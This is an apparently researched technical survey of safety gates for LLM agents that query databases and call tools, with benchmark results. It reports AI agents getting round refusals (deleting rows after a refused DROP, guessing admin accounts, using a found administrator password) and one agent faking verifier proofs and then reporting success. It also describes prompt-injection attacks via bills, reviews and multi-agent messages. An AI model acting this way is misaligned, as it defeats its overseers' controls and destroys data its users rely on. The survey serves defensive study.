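| | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
| User 2 attends | event 3 | event 3 |
| Title of event 3 | Team lunch | Team lunch |
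| Title of event 5 | Budget review | Redundancies |
| Result of the views | event 3, Team lunch | event 3, Team lunch |
| Answer to the query | Budget review | Redundancies |

The answer depends on data outside the views, so Blockaid blocks the query. It would allow the same query if the application had first queried whether user 2 attends event 5 and received a row. Both databases would then have to contain that row, which puts event 5 in the second view, so the event's title would have to be the same in both.

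In general, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of views, and let $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ be the earlier queries in the same web request, with answers $O_1, \dots, O_n$. A query $Q$ complies if, for every pair of databases $D_1$ and $D_2$,

$$\big[\forall V \in \mathcal{V}: V(D_1) = V(D_2)\big] \wedge \big[\forall i: Q_i(D_1) = Q_i(D_2) = O_i\big] \;\Rightarrow\; Q(D_1) = Q(D_2).$$

No algorithm can decide compliance for all views and queries. Blockaid runs several solvers at once and blocks a query if none proves it compliant within five seconds.

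Views can express rules that a list of permitted rows and cells can't. For example, a company could let everyone see when a colleague is busy without revealing which meeting the colleague is in. Blockaid also never rewrites a query, so it can't cause an assistant to report one store's revenue as the whole chain's.

Zhang and colleagues tried Blockaid on a social network, an online shop and a course management system, and it refused no legitimate query. One of them spent about a month writing the shop's policy, which has 84 views. They left a condition out of a view for the course system, which would have let an instructor see the assignments of every course. They noticed the mistake when Blockaid generated a general rule from a query it had allowed.

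Blockaid saves time by storing those general rules, which let it approve similar queries later without a solver. One page of the online shop took 164 milliseconds to load without Blockaid, 173 with the stored rules and 39 seconds when the solvers had to check everything again. Queries written by a model vary more than an application's, so a larger share would need a solver. That might be tolerable for an agent that sends one query at a time, since a check often takes a few hundred milliseconds and the model needs time to write the query anyway.

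A bigger limitation is that Blockaid checks only reads, so it offers no protection against a mistaken `DELETE`. Zhang and colleagues leave updates to future work. Blockaid also doesn't support `GROUP BY`, which the store manager's query for the best customers used. It treats a request for a total as a request for every amount in the total, which is safe but can cause a false refusal.

Someone also has to write the views. *PIMENTO* (2026) uses a language model to translate a written privacy policy into SQL views, and a deterministic program to decide what to release. The translation can be wrong, as with other model-written rules.

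### Proving the gate's own code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply verification to the gate itself. A language model reads a security request in plain English and a description of the agent, then writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes the contract that the function must meet. For the shop, the function might be:

```python
def policy(arguments):
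    if arguments["status"] == "test":
        return True, "This is a test order."
    return False, "This is a real order."
```

The contract would require the function to return `False` whenever the status isn't "test". VeriGuard refines the pair in three stages:

1. A model looks for ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them or, if no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
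2. A model writes tests for the function and repairs the code until it passes.
3. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If it can't, VeriGuard sends the counterexample or error back to the model, which corrects the function or the contract. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the attempts run out.

Agent Security Bench tests agents with attacks hidden in prompts, tool results and memory. Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a language model that received the same information and judged each action directly. No attack succeeded against either defence, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard:

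| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Tasks completed with a model as judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof may have contributed little to this result. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. The number of completed tasks depended heavily on what happened after a refusal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard blocked the whole action, and 63.3% when it stopped only the offending tool call and asked for a new plan. That difference is as large as VeriGuard's lead over the judge.

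VeriGuard also made no errors on a benchmark about access to hospital databases. On another benchmark, about web actions that particular users are not allowed to take, it caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, and 91% to 95% of its refusals were correct.

The guarantee covers only what the function does with its arguments, which a language model fills in at run time from the agent's input, output and context. If the model wrongly extracts "test" as the status of a paid order, the function will allow the deletion without violating its contract. An attacker whose text is in the agent's context can try to cause this error. Miculicich and colleagues use a model for this step because an agent's data may be unstructured. The shop doesn't need one, since a program can take the order number from the tool call and look up the status in the database.

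### Checking a whole plan

A proof about one function doesn't cover the order in which an agent uses several tools. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a complete plan first and check it with Dafny, an automated program verifier. Their example is a plan for cancelling an airline reservation, which in outline is:

```
look up the reservation
work out the hours since booking
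if hours <= 24: cancel the reservation
otherwise:      refuse
```

Soteria first checks the *tool contracts*. Let $\Sigma(s)$ describe everything that could be true when the plan reaches step $s$, let $g$ be the condition for taking a branch, and let $P_a$ be the precondition of the tool $a$ on that branch. For every call with arguments $v$, Dafny has to prove

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \;\Rightarrow\; P_a(v).$$

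The next property is *progress*, which means the plan has no unreachable steps and can't get stuck. The example passes because the conditions "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case.

The last check is *policy compliance*. The airline requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling, that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the reservation. As a formula, every call $c$ to the cancellation tool needs an earlier call $c'$ to the tool that checks for flown flights:

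$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c'{:}\,\text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.id = c.id \,\wedge\, c'.result = \text{true}$$

Soteria adds a log of numbered calls to its model of the plan, so whether one call came before another can be checked by comparing their numbers. In the example, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny reports the failure before any tool runs. The planning model then tries again, up to eight times.

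Checking the plan in advance also helps with rules about what an agent must do later, which a gate that checks one call at a time can't enforce. One such rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. Soteria can reject a plan that omits this step, but an agent whose plan includes it might still stop before reaching it.

Long plans are harder to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that model checking becomes intractable for long plans with many possible actions. Soteria keeps its plans short by building them from smaller ones it has already verified, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. With these smaller plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

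The agent carrying out the plan is still a language model and may not follow it, so a monitor checks every proposed call against the contracts and rules and blocks any that would break them. When a call is blocked, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. A stricter mode permits only the calls that the plan lists next.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, where success means completing the task without breaking any of the formal rules:

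| Benchmark | Success with no gate | Success with Soteria | Cost per task with no gate | Cost per task with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50 tasks) | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail service (114 tasks) | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with files and other tools (43 tasks) | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. None of the four models broke a rule with Soteria in place, while every other gate in the comparison let some violations through.

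That result is mostly due to the monitor. On the airline tasks, adding verification to an agent that already wrote plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Only the monitor brought them to zero, and it enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations.

The gain in completed tasks is also less certain than the table suggests. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% and AgentSpec on 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks with no gate, counting those in which it broke rules, but only 18.6% with Soteria.

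### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Suppose a model writes `delete_order` and takes "real orders" to mean paid ones. The function's postcondition protects every order with status "paid", and its code deletes any other order on request. The verifier accepts the function because the code meets the specification. But a customer who will pay on delivery has an order with status "open", and the function can delete it. Tests written by the same model may well be based on the same assumption.

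A specification can also omit what must stay the same. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious postcondition is that neither file exists afterwards, but a plan that deletes every text file (`*.txt`) also satisfies it. Meijer therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires every other file to remain. The shop's postcondition has the opposite weakness, since a function that never deleted anything would satisfy it, so the shop needs to specify what should be deleted as well as what should remain.

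Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, found such errors in a large collection of security software, most of it written by AI agents, even though a verifier had proved all 49,280 verification conditions. In one program for encrypted connections, the agent had put two values in the wrong order when deriving a key. Nobody had specified the order, so every proof succeeded, and the mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with other software.

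One agent that couldn't complete some proofs inserted statements that made the verifier assume the missing facts, then reported success. A human reviewer caught it. A gate that accepts proofs from a model should therefore set the specification itself and reject added assumptions. Necula's design meets the first requirement because the recipient sets the policy.

Some of Soteria's rules are wrong in the same way, even though people checked them. He and colleagues corrected several while auditing their results. One remaining rule requires any query containing the text `DELETE` to also contain the text `WHERE`. The statement `DELETE FROM orders -- WHERE status = 'test'` satisfies this rule, even though its condition is only a comment. The airline's policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case.

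### A tool that does more than its contract

The proof for `delete_order` assumed that `remove` deletes exactly one order, as its contract states. Suppose the shop's database links replacement orders to the original and deletes them along with it. If an employee has linked a real order to test order 7, `delete_order(7)` deletes both. The proof is logically valid, but the contract it relies on doesn't hold for the shop's database.

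The PocketOS deletion had an effect of this kind, because removing the storage volume also removed its backups. A contract that described only the volume would not have covered the backups.

Soteria's proofs depend on the contracts describing the tools accurately. Soteria compares each tool's result with the postcondition and stops if they disagree, but by then the tool has acted. If `remove` also deletes another order but returns only "order 7 deleted", Soteria can't detect the extra deletion from the result. Philipp lists similar assumptions. The verifier checked the code that calls the network routines but not the routines themselves, and a faulty compiler could turn proven source code into a program that misbehaves.

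The shop can test the contract for `remove` on a copy of its database by deleting an order that has linked records and comparing every table before and after. It should repeat the test when the table structure changes.

### Data that changes after the check

`delete_order` reads the status and then removes the order. Suppose a salesperson created order 7 as a demonstration, and the customer decides to buy. The function reads the status "test", the salesperson then changes it to "paid", and the function deletes a paid order. The verification condition used one value, $s(id)$, for the status at both the read and the deletion, which assumed that nobody else would change the table in between.

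With an agent, the interval between check and action can be much longer than the time between two lines of code. A gate might verify a plan and then wait ten minutes for the user to approve it. Blockaid assumes that the answers to earlier queries stay true until the web request ends, which is reasonable for a page that loads in a fraction of a second but not for an agent that runs for hours. Soteria's monitor relies on its record of earlier calls, so after the plane has taken off, it still accepts an earlier check that the passenger hadn't flown.

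For the shop's function, the database can test the status and delete the order in one step:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'test';
```

If the salesperson has already changed the status, this statement deletes nothing. A longer plan could lock the rows it depends on, but other employees would then have to wait while the model runs. It is usually better to repeat the important checks immediately before a step that can't be undone. If the tool is an outside service, such as a hosting provider's interface, the data could still change in the short interval between the check and the step, unless the service can test a condition and act on it in a single request.

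## Do these checks stop actions planted by an attacker?

A salesperson can accidentally defeat a check by changing an order's status at the wrong moment, but an attacker can deliberately choose a change to the data that leads the agent to take an action its rules permit.

Two tasks show the difficulty. In one, a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a file to which an attacker has added instructions. In the other, the invented shop's agent removes spam from the product reviews, and a seller has written a review that causes the agent to classify honest complaints as spam.

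| Task | Action the user wants | Action the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | `send_money` to the company's account | `send_money` to the attacker's account |
| Remove spam | `DELETE FROM reviews WHERE id IN (501, 502)` | `DELETE FROM reviews WHERE product_id = 88 AND rating < 3` |

The two payments use the same tool. The two deletions use the same table and the same permission, and both have a `WHERE` clause.

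Let $L$ be the set of actions that users' legitimate tasks need, $G$ the set that would achieve an attacker's goal, and $A(P)$ the set that policy $P$ allows. An ideal gate satisfies

$$L \subseteq A(P) \quad\text{and}\quad A(P) \cap G = \emptyset.$$

No policy can do both if $L$ and $G$ overlap. For example, the call to delete review 501 is identical whether the review is spam or honest, but deleting it is right only if it is spam. To tell these cases apart, a gate needs information from outside the call, such as whether the user named the review or where its number came from. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that Progent stops attacks that use only the privileges a task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

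### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and attacker's goals, and each test pairs one task with one goal. The benchmark plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it while working, such as an email or a bill. A fixed program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal, mostly by inspecting the final state of the accounts, messages and files.

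The benchmark gives three figures: the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. It now has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Of these, 144 are in the bank setting, which has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals.

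### The same bank and the same model

Yu and colleagues ran the banking tests on an agent using Gemma 4 26B, testing each of several defences in turn. Progent had a model write a policy for each task, while NOMOS used three fixed rules compiled from a written banking policy. The table also includes two simple defences that come with AgentDojo. One repeats the user's request after each tool result, and the other has a model choose the necessary tools before the agent starts.

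| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The agent tried to carry out the attacker's action in 122 of 288 runs, and NOMOS blocked it every time, so the attacks failed because of the gate and not because the model was cautious.

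Progent let 16 attacks through, all in tasks where the user's request didn't contain the recipient's account number. Nine occurred when the user asked to pay a bill in the same way as last month, three when the user asked to pay the bill in a file, and four when the user asked to refund someone in the transaction history. A policy written from such a request has to allow a payment but can't specify who should receive it, so the attacker's account number passes.

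NOMOS's rule came from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history. This restricts the recipient however the user words the request. In the same four tasks, NOMOS blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. But it also blocked the legitimate payment of the bill in the file, because the bill's account number appeared nowhere else.

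A bank that uses Progent could close much of this gap by listing its trusted accounts in a fixed policy. Progent applies fixed policies to every task and gives them priority over the generated ones. The automatic set-up didn't include such a list.

### Money that went to the wrong person

Attackers' text can still affect what an agent does when the attack success rate is 0%. In 8 of the 288 runs with NOMOS, the agent responded to planted instructions by paying somebody in the user's transaction history. AgentDojo counted these attacks as failures because they didn't achieve the attacker's specific goal. The rule allowed the payments because the recipients were known.

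With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and the same rules, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments came to $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but haven't tested one.

The transaction history is also a weak basis for trust if outsiders can add to it. An attacker who sends the user a small payment may count as a known counterparty. AgentDojo's tests don't cover this attack because their attackers can only change text in existing records.

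The banking policy also calls for some caution. AgentDojo doesn't supply one, so Yu and colleagues wrote it and revised it once after it blocked legitimate tasks. They didn't consult the attacked runs when revising it, but they did know the benchmark. They acknowledge that several clauses in the policies for the other three settings name the things the attacks target.

### Progent's own tests

Shi and colleagues report better results for Progent across all four settings, with GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The task completion rate fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures that Yu and colleagues quote. The policy written before the agent started work alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

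Those results come from the setting that approves every policy update automatically. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded, but that reviewer had strong security awareness and would have rejected any attempt to add a malicious address.

On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

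The difference between 1.0% and Yu and colleagues' 5.6% may come from the model that wrote the policies, since Progent's rate varied between 1% and just under 5% across the models that Shi and colleagues tried. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel goals in which the attacker steers the agent to another legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop those.

### The cost when an agent acts on what it reads

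NOMOS stopped nearly all the attacks in the other three settings as well, but the cost to legitimate work varied enormously:

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, NOMOS | Tasks completed with no attack, no gate | Tasks completed with no attack, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
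| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule in these settings blocks the agent from writing to any person, channel, web address or file that the user hasn't named. A user in Slack might ask the agent to summarise the article that Bob posted. The agent has to find the article's address in Bob's message and open it, the same steps it would take to follow an attacker's link. Yu and colleagues conclude that no adjustment within this rule can distinguish Bob's link from an attacker's. A gate that blocks about five in six of the tasks an agent could otherwise do isn't usable, so a workplace chat assistant needs a different defence.

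Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend a hotel in its answer, and a gate on tool calls doesn't check answers. The fifth was the calendar event that a weak rule allowed.

The closest measured case to the shop's deleted reviews is in the workspace tests. In 9 of 560 runs, planted instructions led Llama, the agent, to delete the user's own emails or files. The deletions included 37 emails. The rule for deleting emails required only that the user had asked for some change, not for that deletion. AgentDojo counted these attacks as failed because the attacker's goal was to send data out, and the gate had blocked that.

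The benchmark can also overcount successful attacks. It scores one Slack goal by the calls the agent attempts, so it counted 11 attacks on Llama as successful even though NOMOS had blocked every malicious call. Anyone comparing gates by attack success rate should therefore also examine which actions ran.

### Tracking where each value came from

NOMOS searches the user's messages and trusted records for a value. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead records the origin of every value as the agent works. It uses two models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan.

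For the bill, the plan might be:

```python
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount = ask_quarantined("How much is due?", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
```

The model that writes the plan never reads the bill, so text in the bill can't add a step to the plan. The attacker therefore can't make the agent change the password or forward an email, but can still influence the value of `account`, which is enough for the payment attack.

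To guard against actions planted by an attacker, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call. For example, a bank could set a policy that denies any payment whose recipient came from a file.

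CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It uses four levels of origin,

$$\text{trusted} < \text{user} < \text{untrusted} < \text{quarantined model},$$

and gives a computed value the highest level among the values it depends on. Text written into the plan itself is trusted, while `account` has the highest level because the quarantined model produced it. One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give is

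$$\mathbf{AG}\,\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \vee \text{amount tainted})\big).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means the condition must hold at every point on every path through the plan. The plan for the bill breaks the rule, so CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent opens the file. It would accept a plan in which the user supplied the account number and the amount.

So CaMeL with this rule has the same limitation as NOMOS in that it blocks the genuine bill along with the forged one. Even with reliable provenance records, someone still has to decide which sources may supply an account number. To let customers pay bills from files, the bank will probably need to show them the account number and ask them to confirm it.

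According to Yu and colleagues' summary of its published results, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. It also reduced the share of completed tasks by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Where the tracking stops

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the applicants into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. Text planted in the database could therefore change the messaging agent's plan, and the applicants' details went to an outside address.

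Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed data separately from instructions and kept the data's labels. The tests used no policies on data, so these figures measure only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

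Tracking can also have gaps inside one agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one in CaMeL's handling of conditions. For example, a plan might set `urgent` to false and change it to true only if a bill contains the word "overdue". If the word is missing, the line that changes the value never runs, so `urgent` keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on what the bill contains.

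Attackers can also disguise planted data as trusted data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that this succeeded in up to 50% of tests against defences that stopped nearly all planted instructions.

### Rules on data flow inside the database

CaMeL's labels describe values in an agent's plan. Data flow control applies a similar idea to the rows of a database. Summers and colleagues published a first version in December 2025, with a policy against prompt injection. It assumes that every table has a column called `sanitized`, which is false for new text from users and agents until some procedure has checked it. For the shop's reviews, the policy would be:

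```
POLICY OVER reviews
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

`bool_and` is true only if the column is true in every row that contributed to a result. Suppose that the table contains these reviews:

| Review | Product | Rating | Sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 88 | 1 | true |
| 502 | 88 | 2 | false |
| 503 | 91 | 5 | true |

If the agent asks for all the reviews, it receives reviews 501 and 503. If it asks for the average rating of each product, it receives only the average for product 91, because the average for product 88 depends on a review that nobody has checked. Withholding that average is stricter than necessary, since an average can't contain an instruction.

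To define "contributed" exactly, the researchers use *provenance polynomials*. Multiplication means that a result needed both rows, as in a join, and addition means that several rows or combinations contributed. If the query also joins each review to a table of products, the result for product 88 has the polynomial

$$r_{501}\,p_{88} + r_{502}\,p_{88}.$$

A database may combine the reviews before the join, which gives $(r_{501} + r_{502})\,p_{88}$. This equals the expanded form, $r_{501}\,p_{88} + r_{502}\,p_{88}$, but contains three row references instead of four. A policy that counted these references could therefore give different results depending on how the database ran the query. Data flow control avoids this by always using the expanded form.

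Recording these polynomials can slow a query by anything from 20% to a factor of 10,000. *Data Flow Control*, from June 2026, describes how its rewriting layer, Passant, avoids recording them by adding the test to the query itself. For the average ratings, the rewritten query could be:

```sql
SELECT product_id, AVG(rating)
FROM reviews
GROUP BY product_id
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

The measured overhead was about 0% on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

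The June paper also gives a policy for an agent that turns receipts into tax deductions. At most half the cost of a meal may count as a business expense, so the policy stops the agent from inserting a meal at a higher share. This works whether an attacker's text or the model's own error produced the figure. When an organisation can define a harm in terms of its data, such a rule is better than trying to detect the attack.

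Data flow control doesn't yet cover an agent's work across several queries, or queries that look for missing rows, such as customers who have never ordered. The protection against planted text also depends on the procedure that marks text as sanitized. If that procedure is a simple pattern match, an attacker may find wording that passes.

### Permitted queries that add up to a secret

One of the policies from December 2025 removes any result based on fewer than three people when a member of the public asks. Suppose the shop applies it to salaries. A user asks for the total pay of a department with 12 employees and gets 540,000. The user then asks for the total excluding anyone hired this month and gets 492,000 for 11 people. Both answers satisfy the policy, but the difference between them is the new employee's salary, 48,000.

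In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified nine patterns of this kind and built a test set of 540 conversations. In their example, a school database assistant mustn't reveal which students have a learning disability, but a user can work it out by comparing several answers that each look harmless. Liu and colleagues argue that rule-based checks miss complex cases and refuse many innocent queries. They trained a language model to judge each question together with the earlier ones, which gives it the information it needs to detect these attacks but doesn't guarantee that it will.

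Blockaid checks each query against its views and the earlier answers, which guarantees that no series of permitted queries can reveal more than the views do. But the administrator has to make sure that the views don't reveal the secret when combined.

A permitted query can also do harm by using too much of the database's time. When a database joins two tables on a shared value, the number of rows it produces is

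$$\sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of rows with value $k$ in each table. If two tables have 1,000 rows each and every value appears once in each, the join produces 1,000 rows. If all the rows share one value, it produces a million. The query's text and syntax tree are the same in both cases, so a gate that checks only these can't detect the difference. An outsider who supplies some of the data can therefore make an ordinary query expensive without writing any SQL.

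*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied six data analysis agents, four open-source and two commercial cloud services. The study covered both queries that use too much time or memory and people who learn too much by combining the answers to several queries. It identified eight weaknesses, tested 14 attack techniques and found substantial vulnerabilities across the systems. Time and memory limits inside the database contain the first problem. The second is harder to limit, because the gate has to keep a record of each person's earlier queries, perhaps over months, and two people can also pool their answers.

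### Attackers who know the rules

Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack, and that a fair test needs attackers who adapt to the defence. There is little evidence from such tests. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including planted instructions to widen the policy, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly.

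Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS with text claiming that the account holder had already approved the payment. None of the 144 attacks reached its goal, although seven led to payments to known recipients. But the attack was weaker than the standard one, succeeding against the undefended agent in 34.7% of cases compared with 46.5%, and Yu and colleagues had built both the attack and NOMOS. An outside team that had read the rules would probably focus on actions they permit.

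The test also had only 16 banking tasks, so the 95% interval for NOMOS's effect on attack-free work is wide, from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The 8.3-point difference between NOMOS and Progent on that work could also be due to chance. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which outside text sometimes contains instructions that the agent *should* follow. Those tasks would be a harder test for rules that trust only what the user has named.

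The models in these tests are mostly old or small. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Gemma 4 26B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Some models resist planted instructions fairly well without a gate. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports substantial differences in behaviour among 13 models on AgentDojo.

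A fixed rule blocks the same calls whichever model proposes them, but models differ in how they use the calls it allows. Llama, for example, paid known recipients more often. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore repeat its attack tests, even if its rules stay the same.

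## Do these checks stop an agent's own mistakes?

Most of the reported harm from agents involved no attacker. Even a simple check has a fair chance of stopping an agent's mistake, because the agent isn't trying to get around the check. But mistaken statements are often ordinary ones that the agent's account is allowed to run, and a check for forbidden operations won't catch those.

### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

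Kaya and colleagues, who develop an open-source database tool, measured which protections prevent lasting damage. They registered their methods and predictions before the main experiment. Their test database, for an invented shop, has a production area and a staging area. They marked every fiftieth production row as protected, and counted a loss as permanent if protected rows were still missing or altered after they tried the database's own recovery methods.

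In the first part of the study, a script rather than a language model made as many as 22 different mistakes in each of PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, first with full permissions and then with various protections. One was a least-privilege account, based on each vendor's documentation, that could read, insert, update and delete rows but couldn't drop, empty or alter tables. Another was a denylist that cleaned up comments and spacing and then searched the SQL for destructive patterns, such as an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE`. The study also tested a weaker denylist that only matched keywords.

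With full permissions, the script caused permanent loss in 53 cases on the three databases that have user accounts. (SQLite has none, so least privilege doesn't apply to it.) The table shows how many of those losses each protection prevented:

| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Stronger denylist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
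| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator password | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statements written to get past the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction that is then rolled back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
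| **Total** | **53** | **29** | **38** | **41** |

Least privilege and the denylist each stop a `DROP`, because the account lacks the permission and the denylist contains the word. Only the denylist stopped the mass updates, because an account with permission to change one price can also change all of them. Least privilege did better on changes to table structure, where the denylist failed to flag that converting a column to a narrower type destroys data.

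Neither protection stopped the clean-up that was meant for staging but ran on production. Its statements only changed rows, which the account was allowed to do in both areas, and they would have been correct in staging.

The totals are a poor measure of how good each protection is, because they depend on how many mistakes of each kind the researchers wrote. The researchers also wrote the denylist in the same week as the mistakes. The mass updates had no `WHERE` clause and the denylist had a rule against updates without one, so its perfect score on them was almost guaranteed. An agent could easily write a mass update with a condition that matches too many rows, which that rule would miss. The denylist used text patterns rather than a parser, so the study doesn't show how well a gate that checks syntax trees would do. Such a gate might have caught some of the disguised statements, but it would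 have had the same trouble with the staging clean-up.

### Agents that worked around a refusal

In the second part of the study, Kaya and colleagues gave language-model agents tasks on nine data systems, including PostgreSQL, MySQL, the in-memory store Valkey and the message log Kafka. Each agent could run statements, list the stored objects and write a report. Some tasks, such as freeing disk space immediately or repairing a nightly revenue report that kept failing, contained a trap that the prompt didn't mention.

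These are the shares of trials with permanent loss, out of 432 trials for each figure:

| System | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original rows only, default account | Original rows only, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

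Least privilege was less effective on PostgreSQL and MySQL than the first two columns suggest, because it mostly saved a backup copy of the orders table that the researchers had placed beside the original. When they counted only original rows, in an analysis they added later, least privilege made almost no difference on either system. Roughly half of the remaining losses on PostgreSQL, and a third on MySQL, came from an instruction planted in a support note, so those weren't the agent's own mistakes. The rest came from deletions and updates the account was permitted to make.

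In the disk space task, some agents tried to empty or drop a table, were refused, and then deleted rows from the same table. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The permission worked as designed, but the data was still lost. If the error message is only "permission denied", the agent has no reason to think that the data matters. Adding that the table must be kept might give it one, although the study didn't test this.

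Agents also tried other accounts. When the database refused to let them remove a staging table, they guessed names such as `admin` and `root` in 127 of 288 trials, without success. In other tasks, the researchers had left an administrator's password in a table the agents could read. Under least privilege, agents saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a requested schema change that their own account couldn't make. Least privilege therefore also requires keeping stronger credentials out of the agent's reach.

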